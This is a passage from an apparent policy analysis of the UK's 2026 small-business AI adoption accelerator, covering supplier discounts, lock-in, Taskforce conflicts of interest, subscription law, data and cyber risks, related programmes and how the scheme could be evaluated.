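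Canada has also made firms plan before they buy. The federal Canada Digital Adoption Program, now closed, gave grants towards a digital plan drawn up with an adviser, and firms could then borrow interest-free to carry it out. Ontario runs a similar but smaller scheme. It matches up to C$15,000 of a firm's spending on planning its technology, according to Biz X Magazine's *Ontario Investing $5 Million to Help Small Businesses Adopt Digital Technologies*. Firms that finish planning can apply for up to C$50,000 more. A firm that discovers while planning that it doesn't need the technology can stop before anyone has paid for software. But planning takes effort that an owner with three employees may not be able to spare.

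### Price cuts or advice?

A big enough price cut can attract plenty of firms even with little advice. In 2022 Spain began giving small firms grants of €2,000 to €12,000 for basic digital packages, and the firms paid nothing themselves. RSM UK Consulting reported that 60,000 companies applied in the first few months, although only 8,000 had received support by the end of June. Britain's voucher covered only half the bill, and firms also had to find time to install and learn the software.

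The most similar foreign scheme is probably the Main Street AI Accelerator, run by the US Small Business Administration and the AI company Perplexity. It offers US$250 in credits to up to 100,000 small businesses, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *SBA Sees AI as the ‘Great Equalizer’ for Small Businesses*. It started only in June 2026, so it's too early to tell whether firms will keep using AI once the credits run out.

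Some British suppliers would have preferred a tax break to vouchers, and techUK's *Closure of Help to Grow* urged the government to consider one. A supplier interviewed for the evaluation praised Australia's version, which let small firms deduct an extra 20 per cent of their spending on digital technology from their taxable profit. A tax break lets owners choose any product and needs no list of approved suppliers. But for a company taxed at 25 per cent, the extra deduction is worth only 5p per pound spent, a tenth of what the voucher offered.

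Advice helps a different group of owners than discounts do. In the evaluation's survey of 1,003 SMEs, three-quarters were willing to adopt new technology. Of these, 45 per cent said the software they wanted was too expensive and 38 per cent didn't know which to choose. A discount helps the first group, but the second needs someone to talk to. The British voucher scheme launched its discount first and never introduced the planned personal advice, which is probably one reason so many of its users already knew what they wanted.

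Advice can be inexpensive. Scotland's National AI Adoption Programme, which offers mentoring, workshops and grants, helped over 1,000 businesses in its first year on £1 million, according to Holyrood's *AI business adoption programme opens for second year* (2026). That is less than £1,000 per business, compared with £23,900 for each UK firm that used a voucher. The comparison overstates Scotland's advantage, because attending a workshop is much easier than moving a business onto new software, and some of those 1,000 firms may have changed nothing afterwards.

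None of these programmes tested a discount against advice in otherwise similar firms, so support for combining the two comes mostly from experience. The OECD's *Suggested policy measures for the United Kingdom* argues that financial support works better alongside help with skills, and stresses how much owners learn from one another. The accelerator offers both discounts and training, but a business can take one without the other. An owner who buys QuickBooks at 75 per cent off but skips the set-up session gets much the same help as voucher users did in 2022.

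## What do the suppliers gain, and what does a small business risk?

The suppliers pay for the accelerator's discounts themselves, but they can expect to earn the money back. A software company gives up a few months' revenue to win a customer who may stay for years. Running one more account costs it little, so the discount costs the company much less than it saves the customer.

### How soon a discount pays for itself

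Suppose a customer's full price is *p* a month and the supplier spends *c* a month on serving them. The supplier takes a share *d* off the price for *m* months, having spent *a* on winning the customer in the first place. If the customer stays past the end of the discount, the supplier breaks even after this many months:

*n* = (*a* + *p* × *d* × *m*) ÷ (*p* − *c*)

Xero's cheapest plan, Ignite, costs £18 a month. If serving a customer costs a fifth of that, or £3.60, and winning them costs nothing, Xero breaks even after 7.1 months, a little over a month after the customer starts paying full price. On the same assumptions, Sage breaks even about five weeks after its ten-month discount ends. Intuit never makes a loss, because its discounted customers pay 25 per cent of the full price and cost 20 per cent of it to serve.

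Some customers will leave as soon as the price goes up. If 100 firms take the Ignite offer, Xero loses £270 a month on them for six months, or £1,620 in all. If half of them then leave, the other 50 bring in £720 a month after costs, and Xero recovers its loss before the end of the ninth month.

Xero's deals with Lloyds and Santander give some idea of what it costs to win a customer. On the £39 Grow plan, a customer who took the six free months and the £200 gift card would have to stay about 14 months before Xero and the bank together broke even. They presumably expect most customers to stay longer.

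The discount also goes to some firms that would have bought the software anyway. Each one that would have paid full price for Ignite costs Xero £102.60. But an extra customer who stays for three years brings in about £416 after costs, so the offer pays for itself if at least one in five of the firms taking it would not otherwise have bought the software. If the others would have bought through Xero's recent 90 per cent off promotion instead of at full price, about one in 80 is enough.

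Square earns a fee on every card payment once its free processing runs out. Banks, Google and Microsoft offer free courses, but an owner who learns AI on one company's tools will probably keep using them. Sage had already started an AI skills partnership in June with Google and the training company Multiverse for small firms in the North East, according to Prolific North's *Newcastle's Sage launches small business AI partnership with Google and Multiverse* (2026). Suppliers evidently think teaching small firms is worth paying for even without a government campaign.

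### Why customers stay

Lock-in is the difficulty and cost of leaving a supplier once a firm's data and routines depend on its product. Suppose moving a firm's books to a rival takes 20 hours. At £22.70 an hour, the value Enterprise Nation and Dropbox put on owners' time, that costs £454. If the rival charged £10 a month less, the firm would need nearly four years to recover that cost. The first supplier could therefore raise its price substantially before leaving made financial sense.

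A small business's records are the hardest thing to move to new software. Most accounting products can export a list of invoices as a spreadsheet, but the list may not show which bank payment settled which invoice, or include the scanned receipts. Businesses have to keep their tax records for at least five years, so an owner who cancels without taking a full copy may have to pay for the old software to answer a question from the tax office.

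In its final report, the SME Digital Adoption Taskforce recognised that fear of lock-in and unclear switching costs put some SMEs off adopting software at all. It wanted the business and science departments to seek advice on "transparency, standardisation, and data portability" for software that needs a lot of customer data. Data portability means that a firm can take its data out in a form another product can use. If portability worked well, a discount would be much less risky, because a firm could try Xero for six months and then move to Sage with its records intact.

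The idea was not among the Taskforce's ten recommendations. The members put it in a section on future policy, saying they had too little time to investigate it. It isn't clear that anyone has pursued it since, and one of the two departments no longer exists.

### Suppliers on the Taskforce

Six of the 13 members of the Taskforce that recommended the accelerator came from organisations that now have a part in it. Four came from companies with offers: Xero, Intuit, Lloyds and Sage. The other two lead Enterprise Nation and the British Chambers of Commerce (BCC), which help to deliver the offers. Enterprise Nation runs Visa's programme and works with the BCC on Google's AI events. Phil Smith, the Taskforce's chair, thanked two people for drafting its report, one of whom worked for techUK.

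The suppliers on the Taskforce had a conflict of interest, though an open one, since the government set up the group as industry-led and published its membership. The Taskforce didn't ask for a page of discounts. It recommended a partnership and left its form to later talks. There is no sign that anyone broke a rule, but a group with so many suppliers was likely to conclude that small firms should buy more technology and that suppliers should help to deliver it.

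Xero's member wanted more than the accelerator provides. In Xero's *The UK's digital roadmap for SMEs* (2025), he called for incentives that "directly subsidise the cost of proven technology" and a clear timetable for compulsory e-invoicing. Both would bring Xero customers, the first at public expense. Compulsory e-invoicing is probably worth more to accounting software companies than any discount scheme, because firms would need some way to produce the invoices. Tax rules are already pushing many sole traders to choose their first software package, so this is a good time for suppliers to offer one cheaply.

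The Taskforce left data portability out of its ten recommendations, which looks awkward because it was one of the few ideas that could have cost the suppliers money. But it also left out a digital skills badge for SMEs and a plan for rural business hubs, which the suppliers had little reason to oppose. The report also mentions lock-in, which the suppliers on the Taskforce could have kept out.

### Are suppliers the right people to do this?

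The case for involving the suppliers is reasonable. Accounting software companies and banks deal with many small firms and can see where those firms get into difficulty, and the discounts cost the taxpayer little. In *Financial Services*, a written answer to Parliament, the minister Baroness Lloyd (2026) said it was important to work with industry, including financial firms, on AI adoption. The Taskforce also believed the private sector could play an important part in delivery.

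Supporters can also point out that the page lists the rivals Intuit, Sage and Xero together, so the government isn't steering owners to one of them. But these are the only three accounting suppliers on the page. Help to Grow: Digital also launched with three (Sage, Crunch and Intuit), and ACCA, an accountants' professional body, complained in 2022 about how little choice that gave. It also isn't clear how a smaller company with a better product for, say, childminders could join the accelerator.

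The Taskforce also reported that SMEs want impartial advice on which AI tools to adopt, which companies selling those tools can't easily provide. The government could provide some of that advice by publishing a table comparing the offers' full prices, cancellation terms and export options. This would cost very little and wouldn't require any supplier to leave the scheme.

### Early reactions

Most of the early praise came from people involved in the scheme. Ministers and Smith welcomed it, and Young reported that BT and Small Business Britain had used the launch to extend their partnership on digital skills. The trade press was more cautious. Business Quarter told readers to check how long each offer lasts and who is eligible, and Faisal noted that some of the trials lead to paid products.

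The FSB, the BCC and rival software companies don't seem to have criticised the scheme publicly in its first few days. The BCC is involved in the scheme. The FSB had a seat on the Taskforce but has no role in any of the offers whose details are known, so of the three, its criticism would be the most useful.

Months before the launch, the FSB had set out what it wanted. Clark (2026), in *Trust gap threatens small business AI opportunities, FSB warns*, describes its proposal for compulsory "model cards", standard labels on which an AI provider would state:

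- where it stores a business's data
- whether it trains its models on that data
- who owns what the system produces
- who is responsible if something goes wrong

The FSB also asked for tax incentives and for certification schemes to help firms identify trustworthy AI tools. It repeated its call for model cards after the change of prime minister in July, according to Caterer Licensee's *Burnham Government's AI Reset Must Build Trust in AI Among Small Firms*. The accelerator lowers the price of some tools, but an owner still has to look for those four answers in each supplier's terms.

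### When the discount runs out

The higher the percentage off, the bigger the jump at the end. A price that has been 95 per cent off rises twentyfold, one that has been 90 per cent off rises tenfold, and one that has been 75 per cent off rises fourfold. For a business that signs up in early December 2026:

| Offer | Monthly price during the discount | Full monthly price | When full price starts |
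|---|---|---|---|
| Xero Grow | £1.95 | £39 | June 2027 |
| Sage Standard | £4.30 | £43 | October 2027 |
| QuickBooks | A quarter of full price | Depends on the plan | December 2027 |

A payment of £1.95 is easy to overlook on a bank statement. An owner who stops using Xero Grow in the spring but forgets to cancel will pay £234 between June and November, more than the £222.30 the discount saved.

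A new law on subscriptions deals with exactly this problem, but only for consumers. Under the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024*, a subscription contract is one "between a trader and a consumer". It can include a discounted trial that renews automatically at a higher rate, as Taylor Wessing (2026), a law firm, explains. Another law firm's guide, TLT's *DMCC Act subscription contracts regime brought forward by the PM*, describes what consumers will get:

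- the monthly cost and the minimum total, together in one place, before they sign up
- a reminder before a free or discounted period ends
- 14 days to cancel after the first payment that follows such a period
- a simple way to cancel online if they signed up online

The government had planned to start these rules in spring 2027, then brought the date forward to 1 January, according to Anthony Collins' *Consumer rights*. In August TLT noted that the detailed regulations and guidance were still missing.

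In UK law, a consumer is generally an individual acting wholly or mainly outside their business. A limited company can't be a consumer, and a sole trader who buys bookkeeping software for work can't be one either, even though they may have no more time or legal help than any other individual. A freelancer who pays for Zoom mainly to talk to family could be a borderline case, but accounting software has very few private uses.

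Suppliers that sell to both households and businesses may find it simpler to send everyone the same reminders, but the Act doesn't require them to remind businesses. A business customer has to rely mostly on the contract and its own calendar reminders.

### The regulator and Microsoft

The same Act could also help businesses by letting the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) give "strategic market status" to a company with substantial and entrenched power in a digital market, and then impose rules on how it behaves. The CMA proposed that status for Microsoft's business software in its *Proposed decision* (2026), dated 16 October. Salvador (2026) reported in *UK regulator proposes new oversight of Microsoft business software* that more than a million UK businesses and public bodies use these products.

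The CMA is concerned that Microsoft makes it too hard for customers to switch (Woollacott, 2026, *Microsoft’s business software practices under scrutiny by UK markets regulator*). It is also looking at how Microsoft bundles its products and at the position of rivals to Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant (Ingham, 2026, *Microsoft faces tougher UK oversight under CMA proposal*). Its concerns about cloud services include Microsoft's licensing practices (The News International, 2026, *UK regulator targets Microsoft’s business software over competition concerns*). Licence terms can affect what companies pay to run Microsoft software on computing power rented from a rival.

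Small organisations have an interest in the investigation too, and *The £1,100 lock-in* (Adshead, 2026) reports that a parish council was among those that responded. Microsoft is also one of the 17 firms in the accelerator, and Dell's starter kit includes a trial of Microsoft 365. One part of the state is therefore promoting Microsoft's help to small businesses while another examines whether Microsoft's customers can leave.

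The consultation closed on 13 November, according to Telecompaper's *CMA proposes Strategic Market Status designation for Microsoft*. Strategic market status doesn't change contracts by itself. The CMA has to write specific rules afterwards, so a firm signing up this month can't count on easier switching. The investigation also doesn't cover accounting software, which has the accelerator's largest discounts.

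The CMA has also opened two consumer cases about subscriptions, according to TLT. One concerns Adobe's exit fees, and the other concerns whether Microsoft's automatic renewals mislead customers. Neither case is a finding against the company. Business customers should look out for these practices too.

### Customer data and wrong answers

A hairdresser might paste a client list into a chatbot and ask it to write appointment reminders. If the list includes notes on allergies, the hairdresser has given health information to another company. Under UK data protection law, the business that decides how to use personal data stays responsible for it, even when a supplier's software processes it. The business needs a lawful reason for using the data, must tell customers how it uses their data, and should share no more than the task requires. It also needs a contract that obliges the supplier to follow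 its instructions and protect the data. The hairdresser could leave out the names and allergies and ask for a reminder template instead.

Staff may be doing this without the owner's knowledge. Keith Hickson, a data protection consultant whom Clark quotes, warned that employees use tools they haven't learned to use properly and put sensitive data into systems "nobody has vetted". His examples include an AI search feature that exposes staff records and a tool that uses personal data in ways the firm's privacy policy doesn't allow.

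Chatbots sold to organisations usually come with stronger promises about data than free personal accounts. A business in eBay's programme gets ChatGPT Enterprise for an extra six months, and when that ends, its staff may well start putting the same customer files into free accounts. The owner should decide in advance whether to pay for the tool or stop using it.

AI tools also make mistakes, and customers usually hold the business responsible. If an AI receptionist wrongly tells a caller that a dish contains no nuts, the restaurant has to answer to the customer, even though a phone company supplied the tool. Taxpayers are likewise responsible for errors in their tax returns, even if software sorted the receipts. In the FSB's research, 30 per cent of small firms worried about legal liability from AI and 27 per cent were unsure how to use it legally, ethically and responsibly.

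Suppliers' contracts may offer little compensation. Business software companies often limit their liability to what the customer has paid over a period such as a year. After six months at 95 per cent off, an Ignite customer has paid £5.40. Owners can reduce the risk by starting with work where a mistake would be easy to spot and do little harm, such as a first draft of a social media post, and by having a person check anything about tax, safety or money.

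### Protection against cyber attack

Each new online tool adds another password for a criminal to steal. A thief who gets into a firm's email or accounting software can send its customers a genuine-looking invoice with different bank details. Free training helps, but the business also has to set up its systems securely.

The National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber security authority, offers a free Cyber Action Toolkit for sole traders and small businesses. According to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, the toolkit gives each firm personalised steps to protect itself against phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords), email hacking and ransomware, which locks a firm's files until it pays.

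Cyber Essentials is a certificate for organisations that have five basic protections in place: firewalls, secure settings, prompt software updates, control over who can access what, and defences against malicious software. These protections guard against common attacks, and the certificate can reassure customers. It doesn't show that an AI tool gives correct answers or that a firm may lawfully put customer data into the tool.

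Since November 2026, SMEs have been able to buy a Cyber Essentials certificate at 75 per cent off, for £80 to £125 plus VAT, according to DIGIT's *UK Gov Offers SMEs 75% Cyber Essentials Discount* (2026). That implies full prices of £320 to £500. Certificates last a year, so a firm may want to ask what renewal will cost. Some SMEs can get certified for free, because more than 230 companies have signed a pledge that lets them refer their suppliers for free certification. A bakery that sells to a supermarket, for example, could ask whether the supermarket can refer it before paying for a certificate.

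DIGIT puts the average cost of a significant attack at £195,000 for organisations in general. A café would normally lose far less, but a week without card payments or bookings could still cost a small firm much more than £80.

### Terms to check before signing up

- **Price:** the date the discount ends, the full price after that, and whether extras such as payroll are included
- **Cancellation:** how to cancel, how much notice to give, and whether there is an exit fee or a minimum term
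- **Records:** what the firm can export, in what format, and how long it can still log in after cancelling
- **Customer data:** where the supplier stores it, and whether it trains AI on it
- **Mistakes:** what the supplier will pay if its product causes a loss
- **Other deals:** whether a bank or the supplier's own website offers more, and whether taking this offer rules that out

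## What does the scheme cost the public, and how will anyone know whether it works?

The accelerator probably costs taxpayers very little. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade announced no public money for it, and the suppliers pay for their own discounts. The remaining costs are officials' time, the campaign page and a share of the festival, and the department doesn't seem to have published a figure for these. Five officials working on the scheme for a year might cost £400,000, or about 2 per cent of the final bill for Help to Grow: Digital.

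Some public money may indirectly help fund the offers. Lloyds's "fully funded" apprenticeships are the most likely case, because the government and a levy on large employers pay for most apprenticeship training in England. Barclays' Eagle Labs network had a government grant until 2025, but the grant was to support technology start-ups.

### Funded programmes that run beside it

It is easy to confuse the accelerator with several programmes that do have public budgets, partly because the same companies keep appearing in them.

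| Programme | Public money | Whom it is for |
|---|---|---|
| The accelerator | None announced | "Tens of thousands" of small businesses |
| AI Skills Boost | A reported £4.1m for its website | 10 million workers by 2030 |
| AI skills and adoption fund, June 2026 | £200m | Businesses |
| Barnsley training projects | Over £800,000 | Care staff, residents, 140 people at six manufacturing, engineering and construction firms, and 20 small businesses |
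| Made Smarter | £99m | About 5,500 small manufacturers and similar firms in England |

AI Skills Boost, a joint initiative between government and industry, has the largest target. It aims to give 10 million workers AI skills by 2030, up from an original 7.5 million, according to the government's explainer, *AI Skills Boost* (2026). The OECD's entry on the programme, *UK AI Skills Hub* (2026), lists a target of two million SME employees within that total. The programme's website, the AI Skills Hub, lists free courses for any adult in the country. The consultancy PwC UK (2026) designed the site with Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency.

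Nine of the accelerator's 17 firms are also partners in AI Skills Boost, according to a list from the SWLEP Growth Hub, a business advice service in Swindon and Wiltshire: Amazon, Barclays, BT, Cisco, Google, IBM, Intuit, Microsoft and Sage. A baker who takes one of Sage's AI courses could therefore count towards both schemes.

AI Skills Boost delivered over a million courses between June 2025 and January 2026, and the hub had 65,965 registered learners on 24 April, according to a minister's written answer from June (UK Parliament, 2026). That would be about 15 courses each, so most people must have taken their courses without registering. At the same pace, the programme would deliver roughly 9 million courses by the end of 2030, but to fewer than 9 million people, because some take several. Neither figure shows whether anyone used AI at work afterwards.

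The hub has also been criticised. Tech Policy Press's *The real cost of the UK's free AI training for all* lists reported problems with its courses: some were fake or no longer existed, some cost thousands of pounds, and others got UK law wrong. An opinion piece in Computer Weekly said the hub cost £4.1 million to build and called it a list of bookmarks with no apparent quality control. Tech Policy Press gave the same figure but stressed that it was unconfirmed. Patel (2026), in *AI Skills Hub risks ‘copy and paste of past failure’*, reported experts' warnings that ministers were repeating the mistakes of the "skills toolkits", an online training platform from the pandemic that closed after two years.

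These critics were writing about the hub, but the accelerator's page also sends people to material that companies have produced. The accelerator's page is far shorter, so an official could check every link in an afternoon. Somebody will need to do that regularly as the discounts expire.

Much less is public about the £200 million fund. Computer Weekly's *UK government pumps £200m into AI skills and adoption* (2026) reported in June that the fund would train businesses and help them adopt AI and use it more widely. The department did not link the accelerator to the fund at the launch. Divided equally among all 5.7 million SMEs, the fund would come to about £35 each, so it will have to concentrate on a small share of them.

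The Barnsley projects give a better idea of what public money can buy. The town became the UK's first "Tech Town", a test site for everyday uses of AI, in February 2026. According to the Cabinet Office's *Care workers, women returning to employment and builders to gain practical AI* (2026), four projects there will share the £800,000:

- Barnsley College will take mobile training units to hospital and social care staff.
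- Atheni will train 140 people at six manufacturing, engineering and construction firms, using each company's own documents to help with quotes, tenders and safety paperwork.
- Fossu will run programmes for 100 residents, including women returning to work.
- Optimise Cyber Solutions and a training partner will help 20 small businesses put AI into use.

If the four received equal shares, the last project would have about £10,000 for each business, compared with a saving of at most £531 on the accelerator's Sage and Xero plans. Atheni's approach also suits the many owners who can't see how AI relates to their trade, because the training starts with a quote or safety form they already have to write.

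Made Smarter, which the OECD describes as a mix of tailored advice, leadership training and grants, costs even more, at about £18,000 per firm. If the accelerator has some effect, it could be good value even if it achieves far less per business than either of these.

### Why the participation figures can't be added up

The department and its partners have given five figures for the number of businesses or people the accelerator will help:

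| Part of the scheme | Number | What it counts | Period | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole accelerator | "Tens of thousands" | Small businesses given training, discounts or support | Not stated | Presumably the UK |
| Mastercard's academy | 1.4 million | SMEs it aims to reach | Not stated | UK |
| Visa's programme | More than 157,000 | Micro and small businesses given free support | Three years | UK and Ireland |
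| Intuit's course | 15,000 | Small businesses given free access | "Initially" | Not stated |
| Google's certificates | 5,000 | Licences | Not stated | UK |

The four suppliers' numbers add up to 1,577,000, more than a quarter of the country's SMEs, but the total doesn't measure how many businesses the scheme will help. Mastercard could count a business as "reached" after sending it an email that nobody opens. Google's licences go to individual learners, so a single firm could use several, and some may go unused. Part of Visa's total will be in Ireland. A florist who watched a Mastercard video, took Intuit's course, studied for a Google certificate and joined Visa's programme could be counted four times.

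The overall figure may be lower than Visa's and Mastercard's because officials left out programmes that would have gone ahead anyway, or because they picked a figure they were sure of meeting. Ministers have good reason to be cautious, because last time they hoped for 100,000 firms and got 830.

The department could reach the promised "tens of thousands" of businesses within a year even if none took up a software discount. Visa's programme would need to support about 52,000 businesses a year to meet its own target, and most of those will presumably be in the UK.

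The number also has no deadline, and it includes businesses that receive help but adopt nothing. The department doesn't appear to have published a target for adoption, a requirement for suppliers to report take-up, or a plan to evaluate the accelerator. It may have private arrangements with the 17 firms. If it doesn't, the government won't have Xero's data on how many customers stayed after six months.

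### The 2027/28 pilot

The department plans to gather evidence from a separate one-year pilot of coordinated public and private support, which will start in April 2027 at the earliest. Organisations can apply to run it until 11 December 2026, according to Business Quarter, and the department expects to decide on funding in early February. The results could inform a national programme.

Unlike the accelerator, the pilot will have public funding, although Business Quarter gives no budget. The department wants industry to contribute mentoring, training materials, promotion and the use of existing premises. These contributions make a pilot look cheap. A company may be willing to lend ten mentors for a year to help 200 firms, but a national programme for 20,000 firms would need 1,000 mentors, and the government might have to pay for them. The pilot's accounts should therefore record the hours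 companies donate as well as the money the department spends.

A year is also rather short. A firm that joins in September 2027 and takes a 12-month discount will still be paying the reduced price when the pilot ends in March 2028, so the evaluators will need to go back to it later.

### A trial already under way

The department has been testing ways to help small firms adopt technology for some time. Stotles' *Project_4692*, a contract listing, lists a first evaluation with an estimated value of £500,000 over two years and two months. For a second round, the Department for Business and Trade (2026) awarded the research company Verian a £316,981 contract from November 2025 to May 2027. It covers a recruitment trial, which compares ways of getting firms to sign up, and an advice trial, which compares kinds of help.

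In the west of England, the advice trial is called Tech Adoption for Growth. Sole traders and SMEs apply for free support with websites, accounting software, AI and the like. The organisers assign each firm they accept to either four workshops or regular one-to-one sessions with a consultant, according to the West of England Combined Authority's *Free digital and technology support to help your business grow*. Verian receives data on every participant that doesn't opt out, according to Business West's *Privacy Notice for Tech Adoption for Growth Pilot Project*.

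This is a much better design than a survey of satisfied customers, provided that the organisers assign firms at random. But both groups get help, so the trial could show that consultants do better than workshops without showing whether workshops do any good. Testing that would require a third group that gets no support or has to wait for it.

The SME Digital Adoption Taskforce wanted the government to "test and learn", but Verian's contract ends about a month after the pilot year begins. Unless officials act on early findings, they will settle the pilot's design before they know which kind of advice worked.

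### What Barclays' earlier grant achieved

The government has already fully evaluated a grant to one of the 17 firms. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) gave Barclays Eagle Labs the Digital Growth Grant, worth £11,694,000, to support 16,000 technology start-ups and growing firms over two financial years from April 2023. That is about £730 per firm. The consultancy Frontier Economics assessed how well the grant worked, and the results are in DSIT's *Digital Growth Grant evaluation 2023 to 2024 and 2024 to 2025*.

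Frontier Economics found that the grant's accelerator programmes raised employment growth by 6 per cent, which suggested £1.86 of economic value for every £1 invested. Some activities were still running, so the evaluators relied mainly on the first year and left out longer-term effects. The eventual return could be higher, or the early gains could fade.

The grant also shows why the number of participants is a poor guide to results. It met its regional targets, and firms outside London received 80 per cent of the support, but they accounted for only two-thirds of the estimated effect on jobs. If both figures cover the same activities, each piece of support in London had about twice the estimated effect on jobs of one elsewhere.

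Jobs were a sensible measure for start-ups, which usually want to grow. They are less suitable for a café that buys accounting software or a plumber who uses BT's AI Receptionist. If the tools work, those firms may need fewer hours of paid help, which an evaluation based on employment would count as a failure.

The choice of comparison firms also matters. The OECD cites an evaluation of England's growth hubs, in which firms that used a hub had 14 per cent more employees a year later than firms that hadn't, and 22 per cent more after five years. The hubs may well have helped, but owners who are about to hire have more reason than most to ask for advice, which could explain part of the difference.

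### From 10,000 sign-ups to 580 new users

Suppose 10,000 businesses sign up for discounted accounting software. In Enterprise Nation's survey, 71 per cent of SMEs already had such software. If the same is true of these businesses, 7,100 are only changing supplier or adding a second product, and 2,900 are new to it.

Suppose that half of the 2,900 new users, or 1,450, are still using the software regularly three months after the full price begins. Some of them would have bought accounting software anyway, especially since tax rules encourage it. To find out how many, the evaluators look at similar firms that never heard about the offer and find that 30 per cent have started using accounting software by the same date. The same share of the 2,900 would be 870.

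| | Businesses |
|---|---|
| Sign up | 10,000 |
| Had no accounting software before | 2,900 |
| Still use it three months into full price | 1,450 |
| Would have been using some by then anyway | 870 |
| Additional users | 580 |

A minister could truthfully announce 10,000 sign-ups when the scheme had produced 580 additional users, about one for every 17 sign-ups. Only the 71 per cent comes from a survey, and the other shares are made up for the example. The result depends most on how many businesses are new to the software. If all 10,000 were, the same assumptions would give 2,000 additional users. Some firms that switch may get a better product, but they had already adopted accounting software before the scheme began.

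### How to evaluate the accelerator

The 870 is the hardest number to obtain because it requires a comparison group. A lottery for limited places would provide one. The OECD notes that the Netherlands has used lotteries to allocate vouchers among eligible firms. If 10,000 people apply for Google's 5,000 licences, Google could choose the recipients at random, and the evaluators could compare them with the unsuccessful applicants a year later. This works only if there are more applicants than places, which nobody can count on after Help to Grow: Digital.

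Anyone can take up an open offer such as Xero's discount, so the evaluators can't keep a group of firms away from it. They can, however, choose at random which firms hear about it. The government could pick 100,000 businesses without accounting software, send half of them a message about the accelerator, and later check how many firms in each half use such software. The effect per extra sign-up is:

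(*U*₁ − *U*₀) ÷ (*S*₁ − *S*₀)

Here *U* is the number of firms using the software after the discount ends, and *S* is the number that signed up for an offer. The subscript 1 marks the half of firms that got the message, and 0 marks the half that didn't. If 3,000 firms sign up in the half that got the message and 500 in the other half, the message has produced 2,500 extra sign-ups. If 15,500 firms in the half that got the message then use accounting software, compared with 15,000 in the other half, there are 500 extra users. The effect is 500 ÷ 2,500, or one extra user for every five extra sign-ups.

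The sample has to be this large because most firms ignore such messages, so the two halves differ by only one percentage point. Surveying 100,000 owners would be expensive. HM Revenue and Customs may already have the data the evaluators need, because businesses covered by Making Tax Digital send their updates through software. HMRC could release totals for each half without identifying any firm.

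The evaluators should count users only after the discounts end. Firms that signed up in early December 2026 would be three months into full price in September 2027 with Xero, January 2028 with Sage and March 2028 with Intuit. A single check at the end of March 2028 would cover all three and coincide with the end of the pilot. Some customers may pay for software they don't use, so the suppliers should also report how many paying customers have done tasks such as sending an invoice or matching a bank payment in the past month.

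The OECD suggests measuring a pilot of AI support by its costs, take-up, how long it takes to get a tool working, users' satisfaction, and improvements in one chosen task, such as time saved or fewer errors. To measure time saved, an evaluator could time how long 200 owners take to prepare a quote before they get the tool and again six months later, and compare the change with that of 200 owners who don't have it. This would be far more reliable than asking owners to guess how many hours a week they save.

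Output matters more to the economy but is harder to measure. Singapore's trade ministry evaluated the country's grants for approved software and, according to the OECD, found that they raised value added per worker (sales minus the cost of bought-in goods and services, divided by the number of staff) by an average of 3 per cent between 2017 and 2020. The smallest firms gained up to 6.4 per cent, and software designed for a particular industry was almost twice as effective as general products. The Taskforce's figure of 25 to 30 per cent covers a different group of firms, Singapore's small shops and restaurants, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that most of that increase had other causes.

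A gain of 3 per cent would be well worth having, but a small study would probably miss it, because a wet summer can change a café's sales by more than that. The accelerator's evaluators would therefore need tax or survey records for thousands of firms. The OECD has recommended a regular survey of technology adoption in the UK, which could supply some of those records.

Going by Verian's contract, a proper evaluation might cost £300,000 to £500,000. The expense could be justified because officials are considering a national programme and the last one cost £19.8 million, though they could reasonably object that the evaluation would cost as much as the accelerator itself costs them. A cheaper evaluation would use only the suppliers' own data. The department could require suppliers to report their data to stay on the campaign page, and an independent researcher could combine the figures so that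 Intuit, Sage and Xero didn't have to show one another how many customers they lose.

Some of this has to happen before the pilot. Businesses have been able to sign up since 1 December, and in a year few owners will remember exactly what they were using before. Each supplier could now add one question to its sign-up form asking what the business currently uses for the same job.
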